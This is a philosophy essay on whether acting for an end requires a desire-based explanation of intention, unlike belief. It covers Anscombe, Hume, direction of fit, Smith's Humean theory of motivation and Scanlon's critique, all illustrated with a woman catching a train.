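# Whether acting for the sake of an end requires a desire-based explanation of intention, unlike belief

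## Why people believe and why they intend

Belief and intention are both states of having made up one's mind, the first about what is true and the second about what to do. People usually explain them differently. Suppose a woman believes that the 7.40 train will be late, because the departure board shows a delay, and intends to catch it to see her sister. If a friend asks why she believes the train will be late, she points at the board. If the friend asks why she intends to catch it, she talks about her sister, and the friend will assume that she wants to see her, whereas her explanation of the belief didn't involve a desire.

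Many philosophers have thought that an explanation of an intention must include a desire for some end, whereas evidence is enough to explain a belief. The usual argument for this claim, called the asymmetry, is that intention is purposive, meaning that anyone who intends something has an aim. Whether this supports the asymmetry depends on a few concepts, several of them hard to define.

To believe that the train will be late is to take that to be true, and evidence is whatever bears on whether it is true, such as the board or snow on the line. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins by distinguishing three forms. A woman who lies in bed intending to catch the train tomorrow has an intention for the future. When she hurries along the platform in the morning, she does so intentionally, which is intention in action. She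 also hurries with the intention of catching the train, which is the intention with which she acts. Holton's lecture notes, *Anscombe I*, quote Anscombe's warning against building a theory on one of these forms alone. Someone who considered only the woman in bed might conclude that intention always concerns the future, which is false of the woman on the platform.

The woman in bed also matters because she has not yet acted, so the only thing to explain is her being settled on an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), cases like this changed Donald Davidson's mind. In 1963 he had held that to state the intention with which someone acts is to redescribe the action in terms of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. By 1978 he accepted that a person can intend something without taking any step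 towards it, and most later philosophers have followed him in treating intention as a state of mind in its own right.

An end is what someone does a thing for, and a means is what she does to reach it. The same thing can be both. For example, a woman buys a ticket so she can board a train, boards it to get to her sister's town, and goes there to see her sister. Getting to the town is her end in boarding the train and a means to seeing her sister.

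"Desire" is the most troublesome term because it has two senses. In the broad sense, it covers any state that disposes a person to bring something about, whatever its source and however it feels. In the narrow sense, it means a felt or independent liking, urge or inclination. Suppose the sister is ill and bad-tempered, and the woman is going because she promised. She may sincerely say that she doesn't want to go. This is true in the narrow sense but false in the broad one, because her being on the platform shows that she is disposed to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a consensus that intending to do something entails wanting to do it in a motivational sense, the sense in which trying to get a thing is the basic sign of wanting it. On this account, the woman has a volition to go but no appetite for it.

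### What explains and what justifies

The reason that moves someone to act may be a poor one, and there may be a good reason for the act that doesn't move him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) illustrates this with two knights. Galahad is sticking pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and an acquaintance has persuaded him that this will destroy them. His hatred and his belief explain what he is doing but don't justify it. Lancelot is campaigning for the rainforest solely to impress Guinevere. Saving the rainforest may well justify the campaign, but it cannot explain why he campaigns, because he doesn't care about it.

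Beliefs divide in the same way. Suppose the station has just announced a signal failure, but the woman has headphones on and missed it. The announcement justifies believing that the train will be late, but it doesn't explain why she believes it. Or suppose that she is late herself and believes the train will be delayed mainly because she hopes it will be. Here a desire explains a belief, but the asymmetry only needs to cover explanations that give a person's own reasons. Her hope explains her belief without being her reason for it, much as tiredness, drink and testosterone explain some of what people do without being their reasons for doing it. Her reasons for believing are pieces of evidence, while defenders of the asymmetry claim that her reasons for intending involve a desire.

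The claim that acting for an end requires a desire is only about what explains action. Whether people's desires determine what they have justifying reason to do is a separate dispute, in which T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit oppose desire-based theorists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons, Parfit accuses many opponents of confusing reasons that justify with reasons that explain. A philosopher could agree with him about justification and still hold that nobody acts without a desire.

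### The student who is going to fail

Anscombe distinguished believing from intending using the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." The student may be predicting that she will fail or announcing that she means to. Anscombe proposed to tell the two apart by the justification, if any, that the speaker would offer. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) gives examples of such justifications. If the student is predicting, she might say that she has failed every other exam in the class, which is evidence that she will fail this one. If she is expressing an intention, she might say that she really wants to annoy her parents. This explains why failing attracts her but, on the face of it, is no evidence that she will fail.

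Speaks notes that a student who intends to fail might defend her statement by saying that she always does what she wants, which looks like evidence. But this supports the statement only if we assume that she already intends to fail, so the contrast between belief and intention still holds.

Marušić and Schwenkler point out in *Intending is Believing* that the same fact can be a reason to believe something or a reason to intend it. The difference therefore doesn't lie in which facts the speaker cites. Because an exam is very hard, one student might conclude that she will probably fail it, and another might decide to fail it to prove a point. The first thinks the difficulty makes failure likely, while the second thinks it makes failure worthwhile.

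People should also respond differently to bad news depending on whether they predict an outcome or intend it. Suppose the woman learns that her train leaves in two minutes from the far platform. If she had only been predicting that she would catch it, she should now be less sure, but since she intends to catch it, she may sensibly run. She may instead decide that the visit isn't worth running for, which is also a practical conclusion. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, she is rationally required to weaken or give up her view that she will catch the train only if she has evidence that she can't.

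An answer to "Why?" that mentions no evidence need not give a reason for acting. In one of Anscombe's examples, "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled," the speaker gives a cause. Speaks therefore distinguishes between using "Why?" to ask for evidence, for a cause and for the agent's reasons. The asymmetry is between evidential answers and reason-giving ones, and does not involve causal answers.

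So far, nothing clearly shows that a desire explains the student's intention. When she says that she wants to annoy her parents, she does report a desire, but she could have given the same reason by saying "It will annoy my parents", which mentions no state of her own. Anscombe held that the first premise of practical reasoning must mention something wanted, but that "I want" does not belong among the premises. Her contrast shows that different sorts of consideration support beliefs and intentions. Further argument is needed to show that a desire explains the intention, and for that philosophers have mostly gone back to Aristotle and Hume.

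### Aristotle and Hume on where action starts

In the second chapter of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that intellect itself "moves nothing", and that only intellect that aims at an end, and so is practical, can do so. He reaches this view by considering choice, which is close to intention but covers only what a person arrives at by deliberating. Choice sets action going, and choice itself originates in desire together with reasoning directed at an end. Purely contemplative thinking does its work well when it reaches truth, whereas practical thinking must reach truth that agrees with right desire.

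Aristotle's account of choice gives a good deal of support to the asymmetry between belief and intention, though less than his sentence about intellect suggests when read out of context. He also draws a parallel between the two sides, saying that pursuit and avoidance are in desire what affirmation and denial are in thinking. His definition of choice combines desire and reason. He calls it "either desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire", and seems content with both descriptions. Readers who think that a desire exists before the choice and explains it can cite his remarks on the origin of choice, while those who think that the desire is simply part of choosing can cite the definition.

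In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume argues that reason alone cannot be the source of morals. His last argument concerns what people do things for. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he desires to keep his health. If you ask why he desires that, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but there too his reasons run out. Hume thinks they have to, because it is impossible that one thing should always be desired for the sake of another. Something must be desirable on its own account, because it agrees immediately with human sentiment and affection. On this view, reason can show a woman which train goes to her sister's town, but it cannot make seeing her sister matter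 to her.

The regress is the less contentious half of Hume's argument, since it is hard to deny that a chain of purposes stops somewhere. But chains of evidence stop too. The woman trusts the board because it has been right on other mornings, and she believes it was right because she remembers it, but soon she will have no further reason to give. Later in Book VI, Aristotle similarly says that the first principles of a scientific demonstration cannot themselves be demonstrated. If reasons run out for both intention and belief, that cannot be what separates them. Hume needs the further claim that a sentiment is what remains when practical reasons run out.

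Anscombe holds that the question "What for?" no longer makes sense once the person has said in what respect the thing is desirable. "Sickness is painful" looks like an answer of that kind, so her chain would end with a remark about sickness, whereas Hume's ends with a fact about the man.

Hume also assumes from the start that people explain their actions by citing desires. The man in his example says that he exercises because he *desires* to keep his health, and every later question is about a desire. Most people would just say "to keep healthy". Perhaps that is short for the man's answer, but Hume doesn't argue that it is.

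### The argument in five premises

Put together, these materials yield an argument for the asymmetry.

1. Whoever intends to do something has an end.
2. To have an end is to be in a state that the world is to fit, whereas a belief is a state that is to fit the world.
3. Every state that the world is to fit is a desire, or contains one.
4. That desire explains the intention.
5. Belief has no end, so evidence explains it without a desire.

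It follows that an intention needs a desire to explain it and a belief does not. In the woman's case, she has seeing her sister as an end; her having it consists in a state that the world will match only if she gets there; that state is or includes a desire to see her sister; and this desire is why she intends to catch the 7.40. Her belief about the delay serves no purpose of hers, and the board accounts for it. (She may have looked at the board in order to find out, but looking is something she did.)

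The first premise has to allow for people who act for no particular reason or do something for its own sake. A defender can say that in such cases the action is itself the end. More depends on the third and fourth premises, which must use "desire" in the same sense. If the word is taken narrowly, the third premise is false of the woman who travels only because she promised. The premise is much safer if "desire" is taken broadly, but then being settled on catching the train already counts as a desire to catch it, and citing an intention under another name does not explain it. The consensus that intending entails wanting does not help, because it concerns wanting to do the thing intended, while the fourth premise requires a desire for the end and requires that this desire explain the intention.

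Philosophers have answered the argument in several ways. Defenders of the Humean theory of motivation, on which every motivated action needs a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, largely accept the argument. On judgement-based accounts, a person can come to intend as she comes to believe, by settling a question for reasons, without a desire explaining either. George Wilson and Carl Ginet treat doing one thing in order to do another as basic, so that stating someone's purpose does not name a mental state that caused her action. Michael Bratman's planning theory grants that intention involves desire but gives intentions their own role in later reasoning, so that an earlier intention can lead to a new one. Marušić and Schwenkler identify the woman's intention with her belief that she will catch the train, which she holds because catching it seems worthwhile. Others take literally Bernard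 Williams's slogan that belief aims at truth. If they are right, belief has an end and the fifth premise is false.

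## What it means to act for the sake of an end

The argument for the asymmetry begins with two claims about ends. The first is that anyone who intends to do something has an end, and the second is that having an end means being in a state that the world is to fit. Both claims need testing even though they seem obvious, partly because philosophers and linguists use the word "telic" (from the Greek *telos*, an end or completion) for three quite different things. It is easy to establish a point about one of them and apply it to another without noticing.

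### Three things called telic

One way to act for the sake of an end is to do something for a further result. For example, a woman hurries along the platform to catch the 7.40 train, and catching it is a result beyond the hurrying.

Linguists call a process telic if it has a point of completion. Walking to a station's far platform is telic because it is complete on arrival, and someone who stops halfway has not walked to the platform. Walking in itself is not telic, because someone who stops at any point has still walked. A process can be telic without anyone having a purpose. The melting of snow off a railway line is complete when the line is clear, though nobody is melting it.

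In *Direction of Fit* (1992), Lloyd Humberstone called an attitude "telic" if the world is supposed to fit it, and "thetic" if it is supposed to fit the world, as belief is. If the woman wishes that the snow would stop, her wish is telic, although she isn't doing anything about the snow and a wish can't be half finished.

Catching the 7.40 to see her sister involves all three, so the example can mislead. Small changes to it separate them. If she paces up and down to keep warm, she paces for a further result, but the pacing is never complete. If she strolls to the end of the platform and back for no reason, the stroll has a point of completion but no further result. So when a defender of the asymmetry calls intention purposive, we need to know what the word covers. Every intention is telic in Humberstone's sense. If the woman lies in bed intending to catch tomorrow's train, her intention succeeds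 only if she catches it, but that doesn't show that she intends to catch it for the sake of something else.

### Humming, doodling and tearing photographs

Suppose a woman is humming while she waits, and when a friend asks why, she says "No particular reason." Anscombe, who picked out intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, thought that the question still applies when it gets this answer, just as it makes sense to ask how much money you have in your pocket even if the answer is "None". But if the woman says "I didn't realise I was humming", she rejects the question, and her humming isn't intentional. So humming that she knows about, could stop, and isn't doing for anything threatens the claim that whoever intends something has an end, but humming she hasn't noticed does not.

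Rosalind Hursthouse described a more violent group of cases in *Arational Actions* (1991). In one, a woman overcome with hatred for someone tears up that person's photograph. She tears it intentionally, and wouldn't if she were calm. But she doesn't think that tearing it will hurt anyone, and she needn't be doing it to feel better, even if she does feel better afterwards. Hursthouse used such cases against the Humean theory of motivation, because hatred explains the tearing and there seems to be no belief about means for a desire to combine with.

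The usual reply is that acts like these are their own ends. This is true of a man who plays the piano for its own sake, since he makes time for it and minds when the neighbours complain. It is less convincing about the humming, because the woman who hums wouldn't mind stopping, and even less convincing about the photograph, because the woman who tears it up needn't value or enjoy tearing paper. One can insist that tearing it was her end because she was set on doing it, but then "end" just means "what she intends".

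A better defence is that people control what they do, whether or not they have reasons for doing it. The woman with the photograph grips it at the edge to tear it, and if the paper is too stiff, she bends it first. The woman humming goes back when she loses the tune. Their behaviour is purposive in that they adjust it to achieve something, even though they have no reason to achieve it. Doodling is a harder case, since a shapeless doodle can hardly go wrong, but a doodler whose pen runs dry still shakes it to get the ink flowing.

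This seems enough to save the claim that whoever intends something has an end, provided that the end can be just the action itself. But it causes a problem later in the argument, where a desire for the end has to explain the intention. If the woman's end is to see her sister, a desire to see her could explain why she intends to catch a train. If her end in humming is just to hum, the desire for the end is a desire to hum, and citing it adds little to saying that she intends to hum. A defender could reply that the desire came first and that she then settled on humming. That may be true of someone who has felt like singing all morning, but humming doesn't require an earlier desire.

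### One list, two uses

On this argument, to have an end is to be in a state that the world is to fit. The idea goes back to a story in Anscombe's *Intention*. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might contain the same words. But if the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change it.

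Anscombe was comparing intentions and orders with records. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, points out that later philosophers put desires where Anscombe had put intentions. Mark Platts did so in the passage that Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, treats as the core of the standard analysis. Platts wrote that beliefs aim at truth, so falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and false beliefs should be discarded. Desires aim at realisation, but being unrealised does not make a desire defective. Instead, "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". According to Kissine (2007), John Searle held that when a belief is false, the responsibility lies with the person whose mind failed to match the world, whereas when a desire or an intention goes unsatisfied, the responsibility lies with the world, at least from that person's point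 of view.

The "should" in Platts's formulation, which he qualifies with "crudely", is hard to interpret. As Frost observes, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit someone who wants to commit a murder out of curiosity. Nor can the "should" refer to what would be good for people, because a false belief may do someone a great deal of good and still be mistaken in the relevant sense.

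### Smith's test

Michael Smith tried to do without "should" altogether in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He meant to use the distinction in an analysis of normative judgement and so, as Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, explains, could not build norms into it. He looked instead at what happens to a state when the person has a perception that conflicts with its content, *p*:

- a belief that *p* tends to go out of existence;
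- a desire that *p* tends to persist, and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*.

For example, a woman who believes her train is at platform 1 will tend to lose that belief when she sees that the track there is empty. If she wants to be on the train and sees that she is still outside the ticket barrier, she still wants to be on it and starts to run.

There are many counterexamples to Smith's test. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) describe Fred, who stays sure that it won't rain as black clouds approach, although he admits that it looks like rain. Some desires also lapse when the test implies that they should last. Sobel and Copp's Sue, a 49ers supporter, stops wanting the team to win when it begins to lose. Law gives another example, from Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women rated their health better than men rated theirs,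 although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that women who knew that health care was harder for them to get had become content with less.

Smith had a reply of sorts for awkward desires. He held that a desire for something also shows in a willingness to enter lotteries that offer it as a prize. Sobel and Copp answer that Sue wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest, which no lottery can award.

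Law offers Smith a more general defence, based on the word "tends". Sugar is still disposed to dissolve in water even when the water is saturated and the sugar stays solid. Perhaps Fred's belief is likewise disposed to lapse, but something is blocking it. But Law then describes drawing two lines on a board, measuring them with a metre-stick, and adding the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer. Anyone who has measured the lines believes they are equal but sees them as unequal, and there is no sign of a blocked tendency to give up the belief. Similarly, Sobel and Copp's experienced driver has no tendency to think that a hot, dry road is wet when she sees a shimmering puddle ahead.

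Smith can't repair his account by counting only perceptions that the person takes to be accurate, because to take a perception as accurate is to believe something, and belief is what he was trying to explain. Sobel and Copp turn this into a dilemma. If the perception involves a belief, the explanation is circular, and if it is a mere appearance, the person can dismiss it. Treating the perception as evidence doesn't help, because the person would have to believe that it was evidence.

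This is a more serious problem for a theory of mind than for the argument about intention. A defender of the asymmetry doesn't have to define belief from scratch, so he can assume the notion of a perception that someone trusts. The contrast is then roughly right for the woman on the platform. It is still wrong about Sue, so it holds for most desires but not all.

### Intentions in the background, and reasons

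Humberstone located the difference in a second attitude that a person has towards her own beliefs and desires. In Frost's presentation, where B*p* means that someone believes that *p*, W*p* means that she wants it to be the case that *p*, ¬ means "not" and the stroke means "given that", the two directions of fit are:

Thetic: Intend (¬B*p* / ¬*p*)

Telic: Intend (*p* / W*p*)

On this account, the woman who believes the train will be late also has a background intention not to believe it if it isn't true. The woman who wants to see her sister intends to see her, given that she wants to. This removes some of the trouble with Smith's test, because people often fail to do what they intend. Fred may intend not to hold false beliefs about the weather and still hold one.

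The telic formula is too strong, though. People have desires that they disown, and someone with an unwelcome urge to murder doesn't intend to commit murder. Frost reports that Humberstone conceded that "intend" was the wrong word but didn't supply the right one. Frost also objects that the account is circular, because it uses intention, itself a telic attitude, to explain what makes an attitude telic. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, raises a problem for Humberstone's analysis similar to a standard objection to Smith's.

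On Gregory's own account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, whereas desires give us reason to change the world. *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar, 2025) quotes a fuller definition, in which a desire that *p* is a state that, if *p* is not the case, gives the person a "subjective reason" to make it so. Paar proposes to use this definition in theories that explain value by the attitudes that are fitting towards it. The word "subjective" makes the murder example less of a problem, because a reason that exists only from the murderer's point of view needn't carry any weight for the rest of us. It is less clear whether a desire gives even a subjective reason to someone who disowns it.

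Sobel and Copp had already argued that no account of this general kind would work, because it gets the order of explanation wrong. They hold that people ought to revise a belief in light of the facts because it is a belief, so the "ought" can't be what makes it one. They compare murder, which is wrong because of the sort of killing it is. They add that distinguishing beliefs as states that ought to be true from desires as states that can go unsatisfied without fault assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Gregory claims to escape two of their objections. Frost's simpler worry about reasons is that anyone who already understands how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action doesn't need direction of fit, and anyone who doesn't understand this will learn nothing from an account that uses the word "reason" for both.

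For the argument about intention, this last worry matters more than the dispute about what makes a state a belief. If direction of fit is just a difference between two kinds of reason, then saying that intention and belief differ in direction of fit adds nothing to what we already learn from Anscombe's example of the failing student.

### Fit without revision

Platts and Gregory explain direction of fit by what a person should change when mind and world don't match. Archer objects that someone who assumes something for the sake of argument, or fantasises about it, represents things as being a certain way, just as a believer does, but needn't stop on finding that they aren't that way. He concludes that whether a person should revise an attitude depends on its aim (truth, in the case of belief), while its direction of fit is a matter of which inferences it can enter into.

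He explains this with a statement and a command. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. If the command "Shut the office door!" replaces the first statement, nothing follows about Professor Smith, because the command is consistent with the door being wide open. Beliefs, assumptions and fantasies are like the statement. For example, a man pretending to be Harry Potter at a fantasy convention can validly infer that Voldemort killed his parents. Desires are like the command. One can reason with commands too, for instance from "Fight or surrender!" and "Don't surrender!" to "Fight!", but commands can't be true, so the premises guarantee only that whoever complies with them also complies with the conclusion.

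The examples of Fred and Sue don't refute Archer's version, since it doesn't predict how long any attitude will last. But intention fits it awkwardly. The woman expresses her intention by saying "I'm going to catch the 7.40", and if everyone who catches the 7.40 arrives by nine, it follows that she will arrive by nine. That looks like inference from a statement. Archer could say that the woman is reasoning from a belief that accompanies her intention, and that the intention itself is like a command to herself. Marušić and Schwenkler would reply that the intention is the belief, so when she reasons from the belief she is reasoning from the intention.

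### Whether one state can have both directions

Their view requires that a single state can have both directions of fit, meaning that it should fit the world and the world should fit it. Smith called this incoherent when both directions apply to the same content, because a state can't tend both to lapse and to persist when the person perceives that *not-p*.

Law disagrees, arguing that different norms can apply to the same state. If someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, the evidence gives you reason to drop the belief but the money gives you reason to keep it. In a later paper, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory makes the case more easily by giving each direction of fit its own content. Suppose that wanting to read a novel just is believing that you have reason to read it. This state is supposed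 to fit the facts about whether you have that reason, and the world is supposed to fit the state by your reading the novel.

*A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope as an actual example of a "besire", a state that is both belief-like and desire-like. If a novelist who has sold twenty copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize, the hope is groundless, a fault that a mere desire for the prize wouldn't have. The hope will also tend to vanish when the committee names someone else, but until then it can survive strong evidence, as desires do. The paper therefore revises Smith's test so that a state is belief-like if it tends to lapse given contrary evidence, desire-like if it tends to persist, and both if it lapses when the evidence is conclusive but persists when it is merely strong. But ordinary beliefs survive weak evidence against them, so they will count as desire-like too unless the test specifies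 how strong the evidence must be.

One of Smith's replies to such cases is to split the state into a belief and a desire. *A State of Besire* objects with the example of Vera and Alex, who each have a lottery ticket, think they might win but probably won't, and would like to win. Only Alex hopes to win, even though Vera has the same belief and desire. Hope may therefore involve something more, but Alex also keeps picturing what he would buy, so the difference could lie in how much he thinks about winning.

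Gregory's proposal bears most directly on ends. It allows that when the woman has an end, she is in a state that the world is to fit, and that this state is also a belief that she has reason to see her sister. Ends and beliefs would then differ in their roles, but she could still have an end by believing something.

### Mistakes in what people do

Frost thinks that none of these versions can succeed, because the image of two directions promises a single relation that runs either way:

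Thetic: Ought-to-Fit ⟨mind, world⟩

Telic: Ought-to-Fit ⟨world, mind⟩

Belief and intention are not symmetrical in several respects. Every belief ought to be true, but some intentions have nothing in the world that could fit them or fail to. Anscombe's example is a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be a mistake. The contents differ too, since people believe *that* something is so but, for Anscombe, intend *to do* something. One could restate intentions as attitudes to propositions, but if any proposition will do, a person could have a telic attitude to 2 + 2 = 4, and that attitude would have no connection with acting. Frost also finds something petulant in the idea that the world ought to fit one's desires. A man who complains that last year's jeans ought to fit him is making a demand of the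 jeans, but any sensible demand would be on him, since only he can act.

Frost instead compares beliefs with performances. A false belief is a mistake, and picking up margarine when one means to buy butter is another kind of mistake, which needn't come from a false belief. Anscombe imagines saying "Now I press Button A" and pressing Button B, which can happen through mere clumsiness. On Frost's reading of her, what a person intends sets the standard that the performance meets or misses, and a desire by itself sets no such standard. Something has gone wrong if the woman on the platform decides to shout to her sister and only croaks, but not if she has a sudden urge to shout and keeps quiet.

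A defender of the asymmetry between having an end and believing loses little by giving up the claim that they are mirror images, since he only needs them to differ. *A State of Besire* mentions the possibility of a normative account for belief and a descriptive one for desire, though it concedes that this mismatch may seem a problem for all talk of directions of fit. Frost's claim about desires is harder for the defender to accommodate, because it makes intention central to purposive action and desire peripheral.

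### On which side intention falls

If there are two directions of fit, intention has the same one as desire. Searle classed them together, and Anscombe's example of the shopper already involved an intention. So the woman who is settled on catching the 7.40 is already in a state that the world is to fit, and her having this end may consist in her intending it. The same may be true of seeing her sister, which she also intends, and she intends to catch the train because that is how she will get there. One intention explains another, and the only desires so far are desires in the broad sense. Smith argues that to have a goal is already to desire it, but he needs more than direction of fit to show that a further desire underlies the intention.

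Intention isn't a kind of desire, even though the two share a direction of fit. Sobel and Copp note that people often have conflicting desires and are aware of both, without either displacing the other. Intentions coexist less easily with conflicting desires. If someone who intends to visit Paris acquires a desire not to go, the new desire has some tendency to dislodge the intention.

Humberstone's version is a particularly poor basis for putting desire first. In his telic formula, a background intention gives a want its direction of fit, so one has to understand intending before one can understand what is telic about wanting. If Frost is right, one has to understand performances before either. Desires may still sometimes come first in a person's life, just as an acorn comes before the oak it can grow into, even though we define the acorn by reference to the oak. So Humberstone's formulas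 are compatible with the woman having wanted to see her sister for weeks before she decided to go, but they give no reason to think that she must have.

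## From having an end to having a desire

Intention and desire have the same direction of fit, but this doesn't show that every intention is based on a desire. The argument for the asymmetry tries to establish that by claiming that every state the world is supposed to fit is a desire or contains one. Smith (1987) gave the best-known defence of this claim in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, and he repeated it in *The Moral Problem*. He argues that anyone who has a reason that could move her to act has a goal, and that to have a goal is to desire something.

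### Smith's three steps

Smith was defending a theory about motivating reasons, the reasons that explain what someone does. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes his definition, where φ and ψ are things a person might do. A person has a motivating reason to φ if and only if there is some ψ such that she desires to ψ and believes that she would ψ if she were to φ, and the desire and belief are appropriately related. The woman on the platform has a motivating reason to catch the 7.40 because she desires to see her sister and believes that she would if she caught it. She could have this reason and still stay at home if she had a stronger reason to stay.

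Smith argues for the desire in this definition as follows:

1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

The first step is that giving someone's reason involves saying what they were trying to achieve. Tiredness may explain why a man snaps at his children, but it doesn't identify his aim. The second step restates this in terms of fit. If the woman's goal is to see her sister and she is stuck at the ticket barrier, the world doesn't fit her goal. The argument depends most on the third step, because only that step mentions desire. Smith supports it with his dispositional account of direction of fit, on which a desire needn't feel like anything.

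Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, explains why he thinks a belief couldn't set a goal instead. He first concedes that reason governs desires as well as beliefs. A man might want to buy a Picasso and believe that the painting in front of him is one, yet have no desire to buy that painting. There may be nothing wrong with his beliefs, so the fault must lie in how he forms desires. Christine Korsgaard had argued that, for all anyone had shown, reason might also include principles that lead directly from beliefs to desires. Perhaps a rational person who believes that somebody wants something, and that she can help them get it, will desire to help.

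Smith allows this possibility but denies that the beliefs would then be her motives. He compares her to someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, and so comes to believe that *q*. The first two beliefs explain the third, but they aren't motives for holding it. In ordinary speech, a "motivated" belief is wishful thinking. According to Smith, a motive is a state that embodies having a goal. A belief is the wrong sort of state to do that, because finding that it doesn't match the world is a reason to change the belief, not the world.

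Suppose the woman believes that a visit would cheer her sister up. If she learns that her sister can't stand visitors, she should give up the belief. But if she is still at home at noon, there is nothing wrong with the belief, since it is still true. Staying at home is a failure only if she was set on cheering her sister up, and the belief doesn't include that. A neighbour could believe the same thing without any thought of visiting. A Humean will add that replacing the belief with "I ought to visit my sister" doesn't help, because someone could believe that too and be unmoved.

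This is a strong argument that beliefs aren't goals, but its conclusion is weaker than Hume's. Hume thought that a chain of purposes ends in a sentiment for which no further reason can be given. Smith shows at most that a desire is present whenever someone has a motive, and he says this leaves open whether a belief can rationally explain the desire. So someone could accept all three steps and still hold that the woman desires to see her sister because she judged that she should. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same volume of *Mind* as Smith's paper, argues that Smith neither brought out nor settled the central issue between Humeans and their opponents.

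Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still thinks that Hume was right about motivation and that motivating reasons are pairs of desires and means-end beliefs. He now rejects his earlier view that a desire for something in itself is open to rational criticism unless everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond criticism would share it. He also concedes that, in a sense, the considerations people attend to when they deliberate do motivate them, such as the fact that someone is in need. But he holds that these considerations motivate only because of their relation to background desires and beliefs. Agents that can't deliberate don't attend to considerations, and he thinks we still need desires and beliefs to explain what they do.

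### The dentist's patient and the promise

If "desire" has its narrow sense of a felt or independent liking, Smith's conclusion seems to have counterexamples. A man going to have a tooth filled will usually say that he doesn't want to go, and a woman may visit her bad-tempered sister only because she promised. The man is easier for a Humean to deal with, because Smith's definition only requires a desire for what the visit will achieve, and he may well like the prospect of a tooth that doesn't hurt. The woman needn't find anything about the visit or its results attractive. One could say that she wants to avoid feeling guilty, and some people do keep promises for that reason. But she may never think about guilt, and if she would feel guilty, that is because she thinks the promise binds her. That thought might be enough to explain why she goes.

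Smith's argument survives these cases because he uses "desire" broadly, but this makes his conclusion nearly true by definition. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, quote T. M. Scanlon, a leading critic of the Humean theory, who agrees that desires in a broad sense can move people to act. Scanlon finds it plausible that nothing else can, since anything that moves a person to act intentionally is likely to count as a desire. His agreement is consistent with his criticism of the Humean theory, because in this broad sense the thought that one has a reason to do something is itself a desire.

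Citing a desire in the broad sense helps to explain why the woman intends to catch the 7.40. If we learn that she wants to see her sister, we learn that she would have looked for a bus if the train had been cancelled, and that she wouldn't be travelling if her sister had come to her. But we would learn just as much from being told that she intends to see her sister. And saying that she is in a state that disposes her to see her sister doesn't explain why she is set on seeing her in the first place.

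Copp and Sobel suggest a sense of "desire" between the two. They use "wide-desire" for any attitude for or against something that can't be true or false. Hopes, fears and felt wants are wide-desires, but the belief that one has a reason to act is not, because it can be false. The Humean claim becomes that beliefs about reasons can't motivate anyone without a wide-desire. This claim isn't trivial, and the dentist's patient doesn't refute it, since his wide-desire needn't be a liking. But intentions are also attitudes in favour of doing something, and most philosophers think that they can't be true or false either. Unless the definition excludes intentions, anyone who intends something thereby has a wide-desire. It would then follow from the definition that the woman who promised has a wide-desire, but not that it explains her intention. If the definition does exclude intentions, the Humean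 must argue that some other wide-desire is present.

### Scanlon on apparent reasons

Scanlon thinks that the Humean account gets even ordinary desires wrong. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says that a person has a desire in the "directed-attention" sense if her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of something. His example is a man who finds himself eagerly reading computer advertisements and keeps thinking about the features of the new models, which strike him as reasons to buy one. He needn't believe that they are good reasons. Similarly, someone who has given up smoking may be sure that she has no good reason to smoke, though something about a cigarette still strikes her as a reason to have one.

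Smith and Scanlon therefore disagree about which part of a desire moves people. Smith thinks a desire is a disposition to bring something about, and a belief only tells the person how. Scanlon thinks a desire moves someone only because it includes taking something to be a reason, which, like a belief, can be mistaken. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or even to avoid silence. He is disposed to turn the radios on, but that doesn't help us see any point in his doing so. Scanlon concludes that desiring something normally involves seeing something good in it.

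Copp and Sobel reply that small children and cats have desires too. A baby can want its mother to pick it up long before it has the concept of a reason, or any other evaluative concept. In ordinary English this is a desire, though Scanlon could call it a mere urge.

Copp and Sobel also argue that Quinn's example of the man who turns on radios leaves out too much. If his arm shoots out whenever he passes a radio, much as people blink, he doesn't desire to turn radios on. But a Humean can explain this without mentioning reasons, because a desire normally involves many dispositions. Someone who wants coffee ice cream tends to look for it, notice when a shop sells it, plan how to get some and think about it. If the radio man has a similarly rich set of dispositions, Copp and Sobel think he does want to turn on radios. They think that if he then says "I have no desire to", he means that he doesn't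 endorse the desire.

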